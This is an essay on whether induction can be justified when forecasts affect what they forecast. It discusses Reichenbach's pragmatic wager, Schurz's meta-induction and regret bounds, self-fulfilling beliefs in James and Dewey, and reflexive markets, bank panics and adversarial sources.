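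The argument doesn't cover the farmers' own question, which is what the price will be next autumn. They have to answer it in spring, and their answer affects the price. Or suppose two towns have identical banks, and each bank survives if its depositors expect it to and fails if they don't. One town expects its bank to survive, the other expects its bank to fail, and experience confirms both beliefs. Investigators who compared the towns would agree that such banks survive when people trust them, but this wouldn't tell depositors in a third town what to expect.

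Even when opinions converge, strategies may not. Biologists could agree on every payoff in the contest between orange, blue and yellow lizards, and the three types would still cycle. Peirce's claim is about beliefs, and it extends to strategies only if settled beliefs about the world determine a single best action. In rock, paper, scissors they don't, unless the other player's choices are settled too.

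### Reichenbach's wager

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past. Logic alone doesn't show it, and anyone who points to past successes is already assuming it. Reichenbach accepted both points in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an excerpt from a 1938 book. He compared someone who relies on induction to a patient whose doctor can't promise that an operation will save him but knows that nothing else could, which gives the patient good reason to have it.

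Reichenbach defined the aim of induction as finding series of events whose frequencies have a limit. Take a series of ones and zeros, and let h_n be the share of ones among the first n. The frequency has a limit p if, for any margin ε, there is a point after which h_n always stays within ε of p. The inductive rule is to use the latest h_n as the estimate of p and to correct it as more results arrive. If there is a limit, these estimates will by definition eventually stay within any given margin of it, and if there is none, no method could have found one.

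Other rules also work. Adding 1/n to the observed share leads to the same limit because the correction shrinks to zero, but always adding 0.1 is sure to miss it. Reichenbach preferred to add nothing because he thought this carried the smallest risk. He also considered a clairvoyant who knows the limit from the start. Other people would have to check her record before trusting her, which would itself be induction.

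The argument sets no limit on how long this takes. Even if 90% of a million results are ones, the limit could still be 10%. Laurence BonJour made a more basic objection in 1986, in a passage quoted by the philosopher Michael Shaffer. BonJour wrote that this kind of justification gives no reason to think that any inductive conclusion is true, and that a complete sceptic could accept it. Reichenbach would have agreed with much of this, since he called an inductive conclusion a wager. The patient's wager is good because he has nothing to lose, so it matters whether the same is true of someone who relies on induction.

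### A source that emits the rarer bit

Suppose a source always emits whichever of 0 and 1 has been rarer so far, and emits 1 when they are tied. It produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so the observed share of ones is 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and so on. This share approaches one half, so the inductive estimate converges to the correct limit.

Suppose a gambler uses this estimate to bet on the next bit. She stakes one coin at even odds on whichever bit has been more common so far, and sits out when there is a tie. After the first 1 she bets on 1, and the next bit is 0. In the first 1,000 bits she makes 500 bets and loses them all. Before the last bet her estimate is 500/999, which is within 0.0006 of the true limit, so she expects to win slightly more than half of such bets.

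Reichenbach's theorem is still correct, but a limit describes the whole series, and the gambler needs to know about the next bit. With a coin, the limit also gives the odds on the next toss, because each toss is independent of the earlier ones. Using the inductive method to find the limit risks nothing, but a gambler who bets on the limit can lose heavily.

She can solve the problem by keeping one count for bits that follow a 1 and another for bits that follow a 0. The bits have always alternated, so she now wins every bet. She is still using Reichenbach's rule, but on better-chosen series.

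However, a source that responds to the learner's forecasts could have produced the same bits. The engineer who retrained her model on all past outcomes saw exactly this sequence, because the outcome was 0 whenever her prediction was above one half and 1 otherwise. As long as the learner forecasts the running average, she can't tell the two sources apart, no matter how many outcomes she observes. The difference appears once she acts on what she has noticed and forecasts 0 after a 1. The source that follows its own past then emits 0, as she predicted, but the source that responds to her forecast emits 1.

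### When the method removes the limit

Reichenbach claimed that if any method leads to the limit, induction will too. This is true if every method faces the same series. But when the environment responds to the method being used, each method helps produce the series it faces, so different methods can face different series.

The asset market with strong positive feedback is an example, with prices in place of frequencies. The price is 1.5 times the forecast, minus 15, and the fixed point is 30. If traders always forecast 30, the price is always 30. Suppose they start with a forecast of 32 and from then on forecast the average of all past prices. The prices are then 33, 34.5, 35.6 and 36.6. After a hundred periods the average is about 53, and it keeps rising without converging. Prices would have had a limit if traders had always forecast 30, but they have none when traders use the inductive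 method.

Checking the clairvoyant's record doesn't help either. Suppose she tells the traders at the start that the right forecast is 30, and they keep using the average while they test her. Her errors in the first four periods are 3, 4.5, 5.6 and 6.6, exactly three times their own. They conclude she is a fraud, although she would have been right every time if they had all used her forecast.

With negative feedback, by contrast, forecasting the average of past prices leads to the fixed point. Whether induction is a safe bet therefore depends on how prices respond to forecasts, and the pragmatist argument was supposed to make no assumption about that.

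### Following the methods that have predicted best

Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, shows that a Bayesian who tries to justify induction by choosing a reasonable prior begs the question, because the prior already determines whether she can learn from evidence. If she has a uniform prior over sequences of bits, she gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 1 even after ten ones in a row, and no amount of evidence will change her mind. If she instead has a uniform prior over the frequency of ones, she learns from the same ten bits and gives the next one an 11/12 chance of being 1.

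An argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam also shows that no method can be the best in every possible world. Given any program that makes predictions, someone can build a source that runs the program and outputs the opposite of each prediction. A second program could then predict this source perfectly by running the first and reversing its answers. Schurz therefore claims only that his method is optimal among the methods a person has access to. In *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* (2008), he proposed applying induction to the methods themselves. A **meta-inductivist** relies on the available methods that have predicted best so far, even if that means following a clairvoyant.

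Copying the current leader isn't enough. Suppose method A is wrong in every odd round and method B in every even round, and the meta-inductivist chooses A when they are tied. She starts with A, which is wrong in round one. B now leads, so she switches to B, which is wrong in round two, and the methods are tied again. This pattern repeats, so she is wrong in every round, although each method is right half the time.

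She does better with a weighted average of the predictions, in which each method's weight is proportional to e^(−η × its total loss so far), where η is a small positive number. Ortner (2022), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction*, gives the standard guarantee that, with K methods, T rounds and a suitable η, her total loss exceeds that of the best single method by at most √(T ln K / 2). For two methods and 1,000 rounds, this is about 19. In the example with A and B, each method loses 500, so she loses at most 519. Over 100,000 rounds, the maximum excess is about 186, or less than 0.002 per round.

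The guarantee holds however the events come about, even if an enemy chooses them. But it requires her to see what every method predicted in each round, including those she gave little weight. The loss must be bounded and convex, and the list of methods mustn't grow too quickly. She must also be able to make predictions that lie between those of her methods.

This last condition matters when she has to predict a definite 0 or 1. Suppose her methods are "always 0" and "always 1", and the source emits the opposite of whatever she predicts. She is then wrong in every round, whatever rule she uses. But in each round one of the two methods is right, so the better one is right at least half the time.

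Ortner discusses one such rule, weighted majority, in which the methods vote with their weights and she announces the winner. He states that suitable settings give it the same order of regret as the weighted average, but the contrary source is a counterexample to this as a general claim. His bound on the number of mistakes is consistent with the counterexample. If a method's weight halves whenever it is wrong, she makes at most about 2.4 times as many mistakes as the best method, plus a constant. Gentler penalties bring the factor down towards 2 but never below it, and against the contrary source she can make twice as many mistakes as the best method.

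If she can make predictions between 0 and 1, the weighted average keeps her total loss close to that of the better method, which is wrong at most half the time. If she has to answer 0 or 1, she can use the weighted average as her probability of answering 1. If each wrong answer adds one point to her loss, her expected loss stays the same, as long as the source has no access to the result of the random draw. Ortner reports that Schurz, who was reluctant to rely on randomness, proposed a group of meta-inductivists who divide the answers among themselves. If fifty of them say 0 and fifty say 1, half are always right, even against a source with full information. But the guarantee applies only to the group's average, and a doctor deciding whether to operate on Reichenbach's patient has to choose one answer.

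### What the guarantee leaves out

Ortner notes that such results are, in a sense, less about learning than about keeping track of the current best expert. They also only guarantee low regret, so they don't account for how the learner's predictions change the events.

Suppose a newspaper predicts each week whether there will be a panic at the local bank. One analyst always predicts calm, and another always predicts panic. If the paper prints "calm", the week is calm. If it prints "panic", there is a panic 80% of the time. After a bad year, the paper trusts the pessimist and prints his forecasts. He is right in 80% of weeks and the optimist in 20%, so the pessimist's lead keeps growing and the paper has no regret. If it had printed the optimist's forecasts instead, it would have been right every week and the town would have had no panics. Policy regret would include this difference, but the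 paper would have to print "calm" for a while, against the evidence, to measure it.

The outcome here depends on the starting point. If the paper had begun by tossing a fair coin each week, there would have been a panic in 40% of weeks. The optimist would have taken the lead, and the paper would have come to follow him.

Meta-induction can also change the methods. Thorn and Schurz (2012), in *Meta-Induction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, discuss the worry that imitation undermines the independence that makes crowds accurate. Suppose a hundred people guess a quantity, each with a typical error of 10 units. If their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is only 1 unit. If they all copy whoever has done best, the average's typical error rises to about 10. Each person had a good reason to copy, but anyone who relied on the average is now worse off.

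Schurz's answer to Hume needs a further step. The theorem supports following the best record, and ordinary scientific induction has the best record so far, so it is reasonable to keep using it. Henderson (2023) disputes this step in *Crossing Levels*. Even if the step succeeds, it justifies induction only while induction keeps its lead. That seems good enough for predicting eclipses, but it is less reassuring for a stock-market strategy, whose record can look best while people copying it are using up its remaining profits.

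### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

Two of the classic pragmatists allowed that inquirers can change the world they are studying. William James argued in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that some facts can't come about unless people first believe in them. His argument covers choices that a person can't avoid and that evidence can't settle. Someone who stays cool towards a new acquaintance until she has proof that he likes her may never get it. James also described a train on which a few bandits rob many passengers, because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists and doesn't expect the others to join him. If each passenger expected all the others to resist with him, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains.

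The carriage has two fixed points, one in which nobody resists and one in which everybody does. A passenger who goes by past robberies correctly forecasts that nobody will resist. Induction converges to the truth here, but it is the worse of two possible truths, and past robberies provide no evidence for the better one. James judges a belief by what follows from holding it. That standard ranks the second fixed point higher, because the passengers keep their money if they all expect resistance.

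But the benefit depends on everyone holding the belief. If only one passenger believes the others will join him, he stands up alone and gets shot. James's case is strongest when one person's attitude makes up much of the situation, as in a friendship between two people. The belief also has to come true when people act on it. If farmers in the mild cobweb market all expect a price of 40, they plant for it and get 25.

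John Dewey went further in *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), where he described inquiry as changing an unsettled situation into a settled one. The situation includes both the inquirer and her surroundings. A farmer with a flooded field inquires by digging a ditch as well as by measuring the water, and she succeeds if the field drains. Dewey preferred the term "warranted assertibility" to "truth". A conclusion is warranted if the inquiry behind it resolved the problem, though later inquiry can always reopen the question. Yet in a footnote in the same book, he called Peirce's definition of truth the best he knew.

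Resolving a problem is a usable standard when the strategies address the same problem. The farmer can compare two ditches by how much water is left in the field after heavy rain. But suppose her ditch floods her neighbour's field, and he builds a bank that sends the water back. She digs a deeper ditch, and he raises the bank. Each step solves the problem that prompted it, but after ten years both farms may be as wet as they were at the start. A rock-paper-scissors player who moves from scissors to rock to paper and back to scissors also solves her current problem each time.

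To rank the ditches, someone has to choose a measure that stays the same while the two farmers respond to each other, such as the crops both farms lose in a year. Dewey could reply that the neighbour was part of the situation all along. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle how much else the situation includes. Bertrand Russell objected in 1939 that nothing seemed to stop Dewey's situations from expanding to include the whole universe.

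### Being right without settling

In their 1994 essay on Putnam, *Reliability, Realism, and Relativism*, Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour asked what reliable inquiry could mean if the truth depends on the inquirer. One natural standard is that from some point on, whatever she says is true when she says it, and she can meet this standard without ever settling on an answer.

Suppose an inquirer answers yes or no to the same question every day, and the true answer is always the opposite of the one she gave the day before. If she says yes on Monday, the true answer on Tuesday is no. If she alternates between yes and no, she is right every day from Tuesday on, although neither her answer nor the truth ever converges. If she instead gave the same answer every day, she would be wrong every day after Monday.

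If the truth is instead the opposite of the answer she gives today, she can never be right. If it is the same as today's answer, she can't be wrong, and inquiry gives her no reason to prefer either answer. So whether she can be reliable depends on how the truth changes in response to her and how quickly, not just on whether it does.

### Learning how the world responds

A defender of the pragmatist arguments can reply that the inquirer should have studied how the world responds to her and treated that as her external permanency.

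This works if the response follows a lasting rule. In the daily question example, she only has to say yes two days in a row. If the truth on the second day is no, she can rule out a world where the truth is always yes. Peirce's argument then applies to the rule, as long as the rule doesn't change with people's opinions of it. Reichenbach's applies to the frequency of each response after each action, which is how the gambler beat the source that emitted the rarer bit. Schurz's newspaper could test whole policies by printing each analyst's forecasts for several months at a time.

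All of this requires her to experiment, because she can't observe the response to an action she never takes. A single experiment can be ruinous, as the example of the unforgiving player in the prisoner's dilemma showed. The rules she considers must also include the true one, or something close to it, just as players need a grain of truth in their beliefs to predict each other.

The rule only has to last longer than it takes to learn. Suppose each rule has a 90% chance of surviving from one month to the next, so that it lasts ten months on average, and that she notices at once when it changes. If she takes three months to learn a new rule, she knows the current one 73% of the time (0.9³). If she takes a year, this falls to 28%, and if she takes thirty months, to 4%. These calculations assume that the rules change independently of what she does. This is still a drifting environment, but the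 rules are what drift, and she could estimate the 90% as a frequency, using Reichenbach's method.

In an innovating environment, a rule can disappear because the learner has discovered it. An opponent may keep a habit for years while it does him no harm, then drop it as soon as she begins to exploit it, so the habit's long survival is no evidence that it will last once she uses it. She can look for a rule that describes how he replaces his habits, and if there is one, the environment is learnable again. But he may also change how he replaces them, and at each level her data come from the period before she acted on them.

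Schurz's guarantee still holds against such an opponent, because it doesn't require him to follow a rule. She can do nearly as well as the best of her methods on the events that occur. But she has no record of how a method would change his behavior until she uses it, and by the time she has one, he may have changed again.
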